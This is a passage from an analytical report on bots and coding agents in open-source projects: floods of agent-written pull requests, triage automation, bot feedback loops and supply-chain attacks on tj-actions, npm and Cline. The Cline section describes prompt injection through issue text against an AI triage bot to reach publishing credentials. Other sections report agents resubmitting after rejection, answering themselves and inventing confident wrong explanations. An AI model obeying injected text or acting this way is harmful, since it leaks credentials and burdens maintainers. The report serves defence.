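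Closing pull requests quickly also weakens the limit, because each closure frees a slot. If a project closes pull requests after six and a half hours and an agent refills each slot immediately, one account can still submit about eleven a day. DataFusion uses both the limit and quick closing, though its maintainers can also ban an account or ignore it.

Stricter projects judge the sender before anyone reads the code. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for. The web browser Ladybird accepts code only from its maintainers, and OpenAI's repository for its Codex agent accepts no outside code. Jazzband, a group that jointly maintained Python projects and let every member change the code, announced in March 2026 that it was shutting down. Its founder, Jannis Leidel, wrote that AI-generated spam had made open membership untenable.

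The Pi project, which develops an open-source coding agent, automatically closes every issue and pull request from new contributors and lets maintainers reopen the ones they want. In *Building Pi With Pi*, Ronacher (2026) counted 3,145 outside submissions in 90 days, of which the automation closed 2,504. Maintainers reopened 17% of those. Including closed issues that led to a fix, about 26% (roughly 650) proved useful. The project eventually merged only 60 of the 714 pull requests it had automatically closed, or about 8%.

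Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 policies, announcements and essays about pull requests and coding agents. Projects most often reported responding by restricting who may contribute. Their search started from a single news article and followed its links, so it can't show how common restrictions are across GitHub.

### Vercel's own agents

Other projects have used agents to handle incoming pull requests. Vercel, a web hosting company, maintains the AI SDK, a toolkit for building applications on language models. By late June 2026, the SDK had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests, according to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026).

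Vercel divided the work among several agents. One tries to reproduce a reported bug, another writes a fix, a third reviews the fix, and a person decides whether to merge it. Four weeks after launch, Vercel reported that the system wrote 25% to 35% of the project's merged pull requests and closed 70% to 80% of its issues. It is unclear how many of the closed issues were solved for the user.

Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, argues that a project can learn to trust an agent whose instructions it wrote and whose record it knows. A stranger's agent may run on the same model, but the maintainers can't see what it was told to do or whether anybody checked the result. That is a good reason to prefer bug reports to patches from outsiders. The agent framework Flue goes further by automatically converting every outside pull request into an issue or a discussion.

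In Astro, a web framework from the same developer as Flue, a bot asks the person who reported a bug to confirm a proposed fix before a maintainer looks at it. Unlike a second agent, that person has seen the bug.

### When an agent answers the triage

With agents on both sides, a contribution can go through several exchanges before a maintainer reads it:

1. A contributor's agent finds an open issue and submits a pull request.
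2. The project's automation checks the pull request, and comments or closes it with a reason.
3. The contributor's agent reads the reason, then posts a reply, pushes a correction or opens a new pull request.
4. The new event starts the project's automation again, as in step 2.

Raskin and colleagues found that bots had helped flag or close 119 of the GitHub pull requests in their sample. DataFusion received replies that were plainly unedited agent output. Electron, a framework for desktop applications, has a bot that tells authors they are welcome to resubmit if it closed their pull request by mistake. A person can decide whether their pull request was closed by mistake, but an agent told to get its change merged may treat the message as an instruction to resubmit.

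If every rejection led to one new attempt, the loop gain would be 1, but most of these exchanges seem to end quickly. The typical flagged pull request had one comment, and authors protested in 4.1% of cases. These figures don't count agents that open a new pull request instead of arguing, and none of the studies follows a contribution through repeated rounds.

Ronacher's account of Pi describes a less visible problem. People ask an agent to write up a bug, and it adds a confident but wrong explanation of the cause. When Ronacher gives the report to another agent, that agent treats the explanation as evidence and follows it. Ronacher's standard prompt tells the agent not to trust the report's analysis, but this "does not fully work". Ronacher now prefers reports that state only what the person ran, expected and saw, with the exact error message. The second agent would investigate the cause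 better without the first agent's guess.

Lamb has seen maintainers approve pull requests apparently because a coding agent had approved them. If an agent also wrote the code, the change may reach the main branch without any person having thought about whether the project needs it.

### Cheap to submit, expensive to review

Suppose a merged pull request is worth eight hours of effort to its author, perhaps as a line on a résumé or a fix the author needs. If it takes four hours to write, it is worth the effort only if the chance of a merge is above 50%. If an agent cuts the author's effort to five minutes, the chance only has to be above about 1%.

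Maintainers spend more time reviewing for each merged change as the merge rate falls. If each review takes half an hour, a merged change requires one hour of reviewing at a merge rate of 50% and 50 hours at 1%. Ghostty's policy describes the effort of writing code as a natural "backpressure" that used to hold back poor contributions.

The open-source AI agent OpenClaw is an extreme case. Bathija (2026), in *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw*, reports that the project went from receiving two pull requests a week in December 2025 to 3,400 a week in February, while the share it merged fell from about 48% to under 9.3%. One person submitted 106 pull requests in a day, typically three seconds apart. Bathija works for Greptile, a review bot company that benefits if the problem looks large.

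Although OpenClaw's merge rate fell, the number of outside pull requests it merged rose from about one a week to about 316 (9.3% of 3,400). To find them, the project had to deal with over 3,000 others each week.

Many of those pull requests duplicated one another. More than ten people independently tried to add the same search service, and six fixed the same bug, two of them with identical titles 94 minutes apart. People using similar agents on the same list of issues will often choose the same task. One open issue can therefore lead to ten pull requests, each with its own tests and reviews, and at most one of them is likely to be merged.

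Automated triage reduces the work of reviewing, but it may also encourage more submissions. Suppose a filter passes one pull request in ten, so a project that receives 100 a week has ten left for people to read. If submissions rise to 1,000 a week, people are reading 100 again. Senders might well submit more, because they lose almost nothing when rejected, and a bot answers in minutes, tells them what to correct and does not get annoyed.

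A strict filter lowers the merge rate, which should discourage people who weigh their chances, but it won't deter those who don't know their agents are submitting pull requests. Ronacher found that a few people whose agents had submitted to Pi had not realised it.

### Is there evidence of escalation?

There is good evidence that submissions are rising and that maintainers are struggling, but not that automated review is causing the rise. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 294 repositories in which Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors had fallen 18% below the level predicted by earlier trends. That would happen if agents simply made pull requests easier to produce, however the projects responded.

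Evidence from individual projects doesn't settle the question either. DataFusion's open pull requests kept increasing after it introduced new rules, but they were already increasing before then, and agent activity was growing across GitHub. OpenClaw's surge came as the software became famous. Vercel reported what its agents produce but not whether outsiders now submit more.

The study by Raskin and colleagues includes some mild evidence against escalation. The number of flagged pull requests was flat from May to July 2026, and the number of newly affected projects fell from 14 to 6 to 4, even though GitHub saw agent activity pick up around June. But tired maintainers may have stopped adding labels.

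A proper test would compare how submissions changed at projects that automated their triage with how they changed at similar projects that did not. Treude and Baltes found no measurements of whether any proposed remedy improves review. They plan a similar comparison for projects that restricted or disabled pull requests, but it will be difficult because GitHub shows a project's current settings and not when they changed.

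### Relief for maintainers, fewer ways in for newcomers

Maintainers who have automated their intake are often enthusiastic. Fred Schott, who created Astro, said that for five years issues had arrived faster than the team could handle them, and that agents had brought the backlog under control within about six months. Lamb values DataFusion's limit partly because it makes contributors choose which of their pull requests matter most and explain why.

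Automatic rejection mainly harms people without a record of contributions. Pi's automation at first rejected all 60 of the pull requests that the project later merged. A maintainer looked at those again, but other contributors may have left after the automatic reply. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience put them off contributing.

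One study found that casual contributors made up almost half of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. A project that excludes them therefore loses very little code. It may lose future maintainers, though, because project owners have traditionally decided whom to trust by watching newcomers' work in public.

Filters based on the sender also detect low effort imprecisely. The Transformers bot lists a new account and an unusual number of forks in one day as common reasons for flagging an author. A student setting up several projects for a course could fit that description, while an agent using a ten-year-old account would not. On OpenClaw, first-time contributors had 8.2% of their pull requests merged, compared with 18.6% for people who had submitted more than five. The gap does not prove unfairness, because the experienced group may have written better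 code. But since fewer than one in five of that group's pull requests were merged, even a long record was a weak guide to whether a particular change was good.

In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 239 practitioners with code review experience put more weight on how a newcomer behaves during the review than on reputation alone. They wanted a limited change, evidence that it works, and a person who answers questions and will maintain the code. A project can ask a stranger for all of these, but checking them takes a maintainer's time. A small limit on newcomers' open pull requests, with exemptions for people whose work has proved useful, therefore seems a better first step than closing everything newcomers send, though it may not be an option for projects that receive thousands of submissions a month.

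## Malicious changes passed along by trusted automation

Projects that reject strangers' pull requests usually still accept them from their own dependency bot. This is reasonable because the bot only passes on new versions of packages the project already uses. But an attacker who takes over one of those packages can get code into the project without dealing with its maintainers.

### How a bad release travels

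Suppose an attacker steals the credentials of the person who publishes my-dependency and releases a malicious version 2.4.2.

1. The registry, the public site that distributes packages, lists 2.4.2 under the usual maintainer's name.
2. Dependency bots find the new version and open a pull request in each project that uses the package.
3. CI installs the new version and runs the tests. They pass, because the malicious code steals credentials and leaves the package's normal functions alone.
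4. Auto-merge accepts the update.
5. The project publishes its own next release, which brings the bad version to its users, and the bots in their repositories return to step 2.

The bot checks that the version is newer, the tests check that the project still works, and auto-merge checks that the tests passed, but nothing checks that the maintainer meant to publish the release.

A reviewer can block the merge but may be too late to prevent all harm. Many packages run a script during installation, so malicious code can run on the test machine, with access to any tokens stored there, before anyone looks at the change.

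Most projects don't merge updates automatically. He and colleagues, cited by Tanaka and colleagues, found that outside automation had merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests. In Tanaka and colleagues' own sample of popular repositories, about 14% had used GitHub's built-in auto-merge on at least one Dependabot pull request.

The best-documented incidents of 2025 and early 2026 each followed only part of this route, and much of the damage took a shorter one.

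### tj-actions/changed-files

A GitHub action is a ready-made step that workflows can include. The action `tj-actions/changed-files` lists the files that a pull request changes, and more than 23,000 repositories used it. Esler (2025) reports in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* that an attacker compromised it with a malicious commit at 16:57 UTC on March 14, 2025, and that all 361 of its version tags ended up pointing to that commit.

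A tag is a movable label for a version. A workflow that names a tag runs whatever commit the tag points to when the workflow runs, so repositories using the action began running the attacker's code without a pull request or a merge. The code copied secrets into the workflow's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, confirms that the compromise could expose access keys and tokens.

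Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) traces the break-in through a chain of dependent actions. The workflow for `changed-files` used a related action, which used a third action that the attacker had already compromised, from a group called reviewdog. When the workflow ran, it leaked a bot account's personal access token, which let the attacker change `changed-files` itself. Reviewdog had been automatically giving contributors write access. Its maintainer agreed that the attacker may have got in that way, but nobody has shown it.

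The attacker also gave the malicious commit the title of a routine lockfile update and listed a dependency bot, `renovate[bot]`, as its author. Such updates attracted little attention in this repository. In one pull request there, Renovate proposed an update and another bot approved it (GitHub, 2023). GitHub's *chore(deps): lock file maintenance* (2024) shows an update of the same kind with automatic merging enabled.

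Accounts differ on whether auto-merge helped the attacker. Unit 42 reports that the attacker added the commit to a real Renovate pull request, which then merged automatically. In the Hacker News thread *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised*, Renovate's author said from memory that the commit was never on the main branch and that the false name was only a disguise. Both agree that the attacker already had write access, so auto-merge at most helped hide the change. If Unit 42 is right, cancelling auto-merge whenever someone adds a commit would have helped. A Hacker News commenter tested GitLab and found that it does this.

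Renovate's author also recalled that the real bot then proposed the bad version to other projects, some of which merged it automatically. Many of these projects had probably pinned the action to an exact commit, which protected them from the moved tags until a bot proposed updating the pin. This is the most direct evidence from these incidents that auto-merge spread an attack, but there is no count of the projects that merged the bad version this way.

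According to Sharma's *Harden-Runner detection* (2025), StepSecurity, a company that monitors CI machines, noticed the attack when its software flagged an unexpected network connection from a workflow. By 23:55 UTC, Semgrep's *Popular GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files is compromised* (2025) was warning that every version was affected, so public detection took less than seven hours. GitHub had removed the action by the next day. The figure of 23,000 repositories is an upper limit on direct exposure, since many of them may not have run the action in that time.

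### The Shai-Hulud worm

Shai-Hulud is a self-replicating program that spread through npm in two waves. It stole publishing tokens from the machines it infected and used them to publish infected versions of other packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported over 500 compromised packages in the first wave, in September 2025. *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2025) reported 425 in the second wave, on November 24, with a combined 132 million downloads a month. New Zealand's NCSC put the second wave at almost 500 packages in *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025). Entro Security identified 1,195 affected organisations in *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech*.

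One way in was a workflow that assigned reviewers to pull requests at PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use a product. A mistake in the workflow let outsiders run their own code in it, and Aikido, a security company, found that the mistake had been present for 74 days. According to ilert's summary of PostHog's report, the workflow leaked a bot's token, which the attacker used to get PostHog's publishing credentials.

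Postman, which makes tools for testing web services, gives the clearest account of how the worm spread. It used packages from AsyncAPI, an open-source project. Padhy's *Shai-Hulud* dates AsyncAPI's infected releases to 03:58 UTC, though Postman's own report, Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis*, dates the compromise about four hours earlier. At about 05:00 UTC, Postman ran an automated build in a repository that had no proper lockfile, so the build installed the infected versions. The build had access to a bot's npm token, which the worm used to publish three infected versions of each of 17 Postman packages within 15 minutes.

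One build therefore led to 51 malicious releases, and each could infect many more machines. At this stage the loop gain was far above 1. No dependency bot took part, and Postman's normal release process did not publish the packages. A lockfile would have kept the build on the older versions. A token without permission to publish would have prevented the malicious releases, although the worm could still have stolen the build's other secrets.

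Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, found the second wave while investigating alerts from routine monitoring of the registry. Eriksen reported the AsyncAPI packages at 10:02 UTC, six hours after their release. Postman's staff had noticed odd publishing activity about two hours before that and revoked the bot's tokens within half an hour.

Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) reports that another automated service, which mirrors npm packages for Java developers, copied an infected PostHog package into Maven. Wiz, a cloud security company, saw no active spread in Maven.

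### Cline and the issue-triage bot

On February 17, 2026, somebody used a compromised npm token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line tool for Cline, an open-source coding agent, according to OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). The only change was a script that also installed the AI agent OpenClaw. This did limited harm because OpenClaw is legitimate software, but somebody could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

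Cline had released a corrected version and revoked the token by 11:23 a.m., according to the company's report, which skybrian-links (2026) quotes. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* gives roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may differ, since one person or build server can download a package many times. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Cline's code editor extensions were unaffected. StepSecurity published a detection report on this attack too, and Microsoft noticed a rise in OpenClaw installations.

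The attack may have come through an AI bot. In December 2025 Cline had added a workflow that used a Claude model to sort incoming issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan described how a stranger could mislead the model through the text of an issue, then use other automation to reach the publishing credentials.

The attacker is known to have used a valid token. The leading explanation is that the attacker obtained it through the triage bot. Cline's own report discusses the workflow, but the AI Incident Database still says the exploitation "reportedly" happened. Whatever the route was, a bot that reads text from strangers should not share anything with the system that publishes releases. Cline has since switched to a publishing method that verifies the workflow's identity, so it no longer needs a stored token.

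The bad version spread because npm runs installation scripts automatically. People mostly install Cline for their own use, so dependency bots probably did little to spread the bad version.

### How many infections came from automatic updates?

Wiz has the best data on this, from the second Shai-Hulud wave. It recovered about 24,000 files describing infected machines, about half of them unique, and estimated that 23% of infections were on developers' own machines and most of the rest were on CI servers and similar systems. In 99% of cases, the malicious code ran before the package had finished installing, so requiring tests to pass before a merge would have been too late to protect the machine.

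Automated systems therefore account for most of the infections, but dependency bots may not have caused most of them. A CI run can start with a bot's pull request, a developer's push or a nightly schedule, and Wiz did not distinguish between these. It also counted infections rather than projects, so a project that runs its tests fifty times a day could be counted far more often than one developer's laptop. Some infections happened without an automatic update. At Trigger.dev, which makes tools for background jobs, the worm got in when an engineer installed packages as usual.

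None of these reports gives the number of infections that began with an automatic update. Wiz's data might make a count possible, because the recovered files list each machine's settings, which on GitHub Actions normally include the account that started the run.

Two packages, one from Postman and one from AsyncAPI, caused over 60% of the infections Wiz could trace. New infections fell sharply after these and a few other projects removed their bad releases. The worm's overall spread depended more on a few widely used packages being infected than on how each project handled its updates.

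### Waiting before an update

The main remedy is to make the bot ignore any release younger than a set age. Renovate introduced such a setting in 2019 because authors could withdraw an npm package within 72 hours of release, which broke the builds of projects that had already adopted it. Dependabot added its version, called a cooldown, in July 2025 as a defence against attacks.

By the end of April 2026, only about 9% of the popular repositories that Tanaka and colleagues studied had turned on the cooldown, most often with a wait of seven days. In almost a third of those, a warning from a security checking tool had prompted the change. GitHub then made a three-day wait the default, announcing it on July 14 in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

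If a bad release stays up for eight hours, as Cline's did, a bot that checks once a day at a random time has a one in three chance of finding it. Among 1,000 projects with daily checks, about 333 would get a pull request. If 8% of those pull requests merged automatically, about 27 projects would accept the release without a person deciding to, and the others might still run it in their tests. If the bots waited until a release was three days old before proposing it, none of the 1,000 would get the pull request.

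Most known attacks are short enough for a cooldown, a wait before installing new releases, to work. William Woodruff, a developer who argues for cooldowns, examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents, where waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases. These lists include only attacks that someone discovered, so they probably make detection look faster than it is.

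A wait in the dependency bot also protects only the updates that the bot proposes:

| Bad release | Time until a public warning, report or removal | Would a three-day wait in the bot have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| chalk, debug and other npm packages, September 2025 | About 2 hours | Yes, for updates through the bot |
| tj-actions, March 2025 | Under 7 hours | Not for workflows that named a tag |
| AsyncAPI packages, November 2025 | About 6 hours | Not at Postman, where a build installed them directly |
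| Cline 2.3.0, February 2026 | About 8 hours | Not for people who installed it themselves |

A waiting period in the package manager, the program that installs packages, covers more of these cases. Yarn and pnpm, two alternatives to npm's installer, added one in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026, according to Datadog Security Labs. Postman plans to enforce a minimum package age through the package manager or a private registry. Even a waiting period in the package manager would not have stopped the tj-actions attack, because workflows don't get actions from npm.

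### What the wait costs

A three-day wait rarely matters for an ordinary update, but it can matter a great deal for a security fix, because the fix may reveal the vulnerability to attackers. If a project would normally install a fix within a day of release, the wait extends its exposure from one day to four.

Dependabot and Renovate therefore open security updates immediately. They rely on a published security advisory to recognize that a release fixes a known vulnerability. If the advisory appears two days after the fix, the update is delayed by two days, and if the developers fix the vulnerability without announcing it, the update is delayed by the full three days.

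An attacker might try to skip the cooldown by calling a malicious release a security fix. A commenter in the Lobsters thread *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* answered that a label on the release is not enough, because a maintainer has to sign off on an advisory. That requirement should stop an attacker who has stolen only an npm token, but perhaps not one who also controls the maintainer's GitHub account.

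Some projects need other exceptions, and Tanaka and colleagues found a few that exempted cryptographic libraries that need fast fixes or packages from their own organisation. The three-day default seems right for most projects, because it is much longer than the typical attack lasts and delays ordinary updates less than the popular seven-day setting.

### If everyone waits, who finds the attack?

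In September 2026, Willison described cooldowns as relying on the hope that attacks will be "spotted by someone else". If every project waits before updating, there may be no one else to spot them.

The second Shai-Hulud wave suggests this is only partly a problem. Eriksen found it by monitoring the registry, a method that does not depend on projects adopting the new releases. Security companies compete to find such attacks first, so they have good reason to examine releases on the day they appear. Maintainers can also notice releases they did not make, even if nobody has installed them.

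The objection applies better to the tj-actions attack. StepSecurity noticed that attack because its software was monitoring real workflows that ran the action. If all of those workflows had waited three days, StepSecurity would probably have noticed it three days later.

Having every project wait before updating would still be better than having none wait. Suppose scanners and maintainers catch 80% of bad releases within three days, and the other 20% are discovered only after projects run them. If every project waits three days, the 80% do almost no harm, and the 20% do about as much harm as before, three days later. The only projects worse off are those that already waited while others updated first.

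Projects are also unlikely to all wait the same length of time before updating. Some have chosen seven days, some will turn the wait off, and people installing a tool by hand often take the newest version. Those who update early will continue to unintentionally warn the rest about malicious changes.

ActiveState, which sells software security products, expects that attackers may respond by making malicious code stay inactive until the wait is over. GitHub concedes that its cooldown does little against dormant backdoors or sabotage by a package's own maintainer. But if the code stays inactive for three days, scanners have that long to find it, and the owner of a stolen account has time to see the release and withdraw it.

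## What the cases share and where they differ

Eight kinds of bot interaction stand out in the records of GitHub and Wikipedia. They differ in what started them, their loop gain, what ended them and who bore the consequences.

| Case | What started it | Kind of interaction | Did loop gain stay below 1? | What ended it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency updates | A package's new release | Multiplying, then triggering | Not at first, but it fell to 0 | No updates left, or a limit on open pull requests | Maintainers and owners of test machines |
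| Ordered reruns | A failed test | Triggering | Yes for sound changes, no for broken ones | A passing test or a stop rule | The project, in machine time and delay |
| Many bots on one pull request | A push | Multiplying | Yes, close to 0 | Nothing left to report | People reading the comments |
| Self-answers and label loops | A comment, push or label | Triggering, sometimes working against each other | No, about 1 | A person who changed the rules | Maintainers and people following the thread |
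| Wikipedia's bot reverts | A renamed page, a bug or clashing rules | Working against each other | Usually, but about 1 in real fights | A person | Editors and bot operators |
| AI review of AI-written code | A coding agent's push | Triggering | Usually, but 1 when an agent answered itself | A limit on rounds, or a person | The agent's owner and human reviewers |
| Mass pull requests from agents | A short prompt or an open issue | Multiplying | Probably, though nobody has measured it | Still going, slowed by limits and automatic closing | Maintainers, and newcomers turned away |
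| Malicious releases | A stolen token | Triggering and multiplying | No for the npm worm, where one build led to 51 releases | People who removed releases and revoked tokens | Projects and users whose secrets leaked |

Loop gain is a poor predictor of how much trouble bots cause. Bots that comment on pull requests have a gain close to zero, yet noise was the problem practitioners mentioned most often in interviews. The Gemini CLI label loop had a gain of 1 and caused people little trouble beyond unwanted email. A gain below 1 guarantees only that each chain will end. It doesn't limit how many chains start, and coding agents start many.

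Problems seem to get fixed sooner when they burden the people running the bots. Gemini CLI's maintainers received the notifications from their own loop and apparently ended it within a day. OpenShift pays for its own reruns and has set two limits on them. But a person whose agent sends out hundreds of pull requests does almost none of the reviewing, so the projects that receive them had to defend themselves. The project whose version number kept rising is an exception, since it bore the whole burden and still took three weeks to notice.

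### Five recurring causes

Some bots react to their own output because they do not recognise it as their own. This explains the OpenJDK notice, the rising version number and Claude Code's replies to itself. It does not explain the Maslow merge bot, which apparently repeated its comment on a timer. Recognising each other would not have helped Mathbot and FrescoBot on Wikipedia, because they had different rules for writing a link.

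That conflict is more like the Gemini CLI loop, where two sensible rules required opposite results. Similar conflicts may be fairly common where nobody reports them. *Source Code Hotspots* (2026), a study of code that changes unusually often, describes a pattern called "Formatting Ping-Pong" and finds that bots made 46% of the commits in it. The figure doesn't show how often a bot was undoing another bot's work rather than a person's. Clashing rules also don't explain CyberBot II, which had a bug, or OpenJDK, where one rule was enough to cause the problem.

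Other bots repeat an action because they can't yet see the earlier one. The coding agent Bob flooded a review bot with requests partly because one session could not see what another had just posted, so a lock would have helped. Poor visibility explains the duplicate submissions to OpenClaw less well, because at least one arrived long after the original was public, and its sender had evidently not looked. It doesn't explain rerun bots at all. They can count every earlier attempt and repeat the test on purpose, so they need a limit on the number of reruns.

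The most burdensome cases have a simpler cause, which is that the output takes less work to make than to check. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and over 90 million by the time the company introduced its limits, while a review still took a person about as long as before. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the explanation, testing and ownership that a generated change lacks and a reviewer has to supply. They also cite Zhong and colleagues, who found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

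Human review is scarce whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. In repositories that received pull requests from both, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents were the only reviewers for 57.6% of the agents' reviewed pull requests and 52.9% of people's. When unreviewed pull requests are included, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. But about a quarter of human comments on the agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on people's.

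Output that takes little effort to produce does not always cause trouble. Maintainers in nf-core merged nearly all of Renovate's pull requests, and Alam and colleagues suggest that automation works best when its changes are limited, predictable and easy to review. The label loops don't fit this explanation either, because nobody had to check anything.

The last cause is trust based on a name, which is poor evidence that a change is safe. The tj-actions attacker listed Renovate as the author of a malicious commit, and the infected npm packages appeared under their usual maintainers' names. Names can also cause mistaken distrust, as when Gemini CLI's automation rejected a label from the project's own bot. But names are a good way to find someone responsible. On Wikipedia, each account name led to an operator who could answer questions and repair the bot.

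Several incidents happened only because more than one of these causes was present. In the Gemini CLI loop, rules clashed and a check of the bot's standing failed, and correcting either problem would have ended the loop. A project can therefore sometimes stop a loop without finding every cause.

### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on open pull requests, attempts or rounds | A number, and the right thing to count | Widely used and praised, but with little measurement |
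| Waiting before an update | Somebody else to find the fault first | Checked against lists of past attacks |
| Ignoring other bots | Reliable account names or types | In use, with known gaps |
| Mediator bot | Every bot's reports passing through it | One experiment with 25 students |
| Division of labour | An owner who keeps it up to date | In use, apparently unmeasured |

A limit works even if nobody understands the cause of the problem. A limit of three review requests stops an agent whether its queries failed, two sessions collided or the reviewer never answered. But it has to count the right thing. Developers of Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, had a bot that marked inactive pull requests as stale and later closed them. The bot was supposed to mark no more than ten, but that limit applied to each run, and closing had no limit. One day somebody started the bot twice. A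 developer saw 50 pull requests updated, and some others stayed open only because the bot had reached GitHub's own rate limit.

It would be unwise to rely on that kind of rescue. GitHub's rate limit interrupted Coq's bot, but it helped to cause Bob's duplicates.

GitHub's limit on open pull requests applies separately to each repository, so it doesn't stop somebody from sending pull requests to hundreds of repositories at once. GitHub acknowledges this and is exploring controls for it. Projects also have to set the limit high enough to spare their regular contributors. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, chose seven because some established contributors without write access had several pull requests open. According to Evgeni's *SciPy limit the number of open PRs*, anyone who reaches the limit can ask for an exception without giving a reason.

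The evidence that these limits work is mostly testimony. GitHub quotes a maintainer of AutoGPT, an open-source AI agent, who said the limit had made the team want to review pull requests again. It also quotes maintainers of two other projects who welcomed the limit, but it gives no figures from before and after. DataFusion got a clearer result by running contributors' tests in their own forks, but this moved the work elsewhere rather than limiting it.

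A mediator depends on either every bot's cooperation or the power to silence them, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that GitHub's restrictions limited what FunnelBot could do. They tested the mediator in a small controlled experiment; the other four remedies have had no controlled test.

A division of labour prevents duplicate work, but somebody has to decide who does what and revise the decision when a bot changes. The Rubin Observatory has a team for this. Many projects now try to ensure that each AI-assisted change has a responsible person. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, 74% of which required human involvement. Another study they cite found that projects with explicit policies had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion in reviews. The policies may not have caused this, since well-run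 projects are probably more likely to write one.

Most projects should probably set a limit first, because it works before anyone knows what is wrong. They then need to look at what reaches the limit. Otherwise a broken test or a clash between two rules can remain for years, doing a little harm each day.

### What the record leaves out

People are more likely to write about bots that go wrong than bots that work, so public accounts overstate how often bots fail. Suppose 10,000 projects each run two bots that could affect one another, and in ten of them the bots get into a loop. If eight of those loops lead to a public thread, and one in a thousand of the untroubled projects publishes an account of its bots, the record will contain eight loops and about ten successes. The failure rate would appear to be 44%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

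In Wikipedia's full edit history, at most one in 2,500 bot edits to articles was part of a conflict, which gives some idea of how large this distortion can be. The rate on GitHub could well be higher, because no committee approves each bot's task there.

The record probably understates slow or small failures. People noticed the Gemini CLI loop the same day, while Mathbot and FrescoBot undid each other's links for two and a half years. A duplicate update or a pointless rerun is too small for anyone to write about, even if a project has thousands of them.

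Studies of many projects avoid some of this bias, but they cover some types of bot much more than others. Of the 2,991 projects in the study by Shi and Gong, 78% had adopted a bot for routine technical work, and Dependabot alone accounted for 1,200. Only 2%, or about 60 projects, had adopted the type that greets newcomers, manages labels and closes old discussions. Bots doing that sort of work caused the Gemini CLI loop and Coq's closures, so the best samples provide little evidence about some of the most striking failures.

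Some automation also leaves no recognisable trace. When Selvanayagam and Ghaleb detected no AI reviewer on a pull request, they could not tell whether no AI had reviewed it or whether an AI without a known signature had.

Almost none of the cases come from private repositories, although these probably receive a large share of agents' pull requests. Strangers are unlikely to flood private repositories with pull requests, but review loops could be at least as common there as in public ones, and outsiders would rarely hear of them.

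Several of the public accounts also come from companies with products to sell, such as Greptile and StepSecurity. Their reports may be accurate, but these companies have little reason to publish uneventful cases.

### conda-forge's update bots

By contrast, bots mostly work together at conda-forge, a volunteer community that builds ready-to-install packages of open-source software, many of them for scientific work. In 2025, its home page listed about 26,800 feedstocks (repositories that each hold the instructions for building a package), 7,200 feedstock maintainers and 26 core developers, or about a thousand repositories for each core developer. The project passed a billion downloads a month that April, according to conda-forge (2025).

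The bot `regro-cf-autotick-bot` looks for new releases and opens a pull request in the matching feedstock. It opened 1,274 of the roughly 2,200 pull requests in the repository that sets shared package versions, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / conda-forge / conda-forge-pinning-feedstock issue stats*.

The bot also runs migrations, which rebuild packages for changes such as a new version of Python. According to conda-forge's *Maintaining your feedstock*, if package A depends on B and C, the bot opens pull requests for B and C, then opens one for A only after maintainers have merged both.

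Each merge can therefore lead to several more pull requests, but the chain can't run forever because the bot migrates each package only once. If every finished package cleared the way for three others and all merges were automatic, the loop gain would be 3, but the bot would run out of packages within eight rounds, after reaching all 3,092 that needed rebuilding for Python 3.14. In practice, a maintainer usually has to approve each merge, which slows the chain.

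*Python 3.14 is already usable on conda-forge (not just available)* (Korn, 2025) reports that just after Python 3.14 came out in October 2025, 1,273 of those packages were ready, 1,115 had an open pull request and 704 were waiting for another package. DataFusion had fewer than half as many open pull requests, at 500, but conda-forge's were spread across many feedstocks with their own maintainers.

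After 100 days, conda-forge had 1,932 binary packages for Python 3.14, compared with 1,435 for Python 3.13 at the same stage. *100 Days of Python 3.14 on conda-forge* (Korn, 2026) attributes the increase in part to the bot and an earlier start. The figures show that the system can handle many automated changes, but not how much of the increase came from the bot.

conda-forge uses limits at several points:

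- The bot stops proposing new versions of a package when three such pull requests are open, according to conda-forge's *Maintaining packages*, and it spreads out migrations to avoid overloading CI.
- One feedstock can run at most 50 jobs at once on GitHub Actions. conda-forge (2026) introduced this rule to avoid "self-DOS'ing" (overloading its own systems), because package builds and the project's bots share a single queue.
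- A program that makes small edits across all the feedstocks must not change more than several hundred an hour, according to instructions from conda-forge. At 500 an hour, 26,800 feedstocks would take more than two days. Each commit also carries a marker that tells CI not to run, which prevents tens of thousands of needless builds.

The project also divides work clearly. conda-forge's *Infrastructure* lists separate bot accounts for package updates, maintainers' commands and administrative work. Within a feedstock, people edit the build instructions and one settings file, and software generates the rest. If somebody edits a generated file by hand, the next regeneration overwrites the change, so it is clear which version takes precedence.

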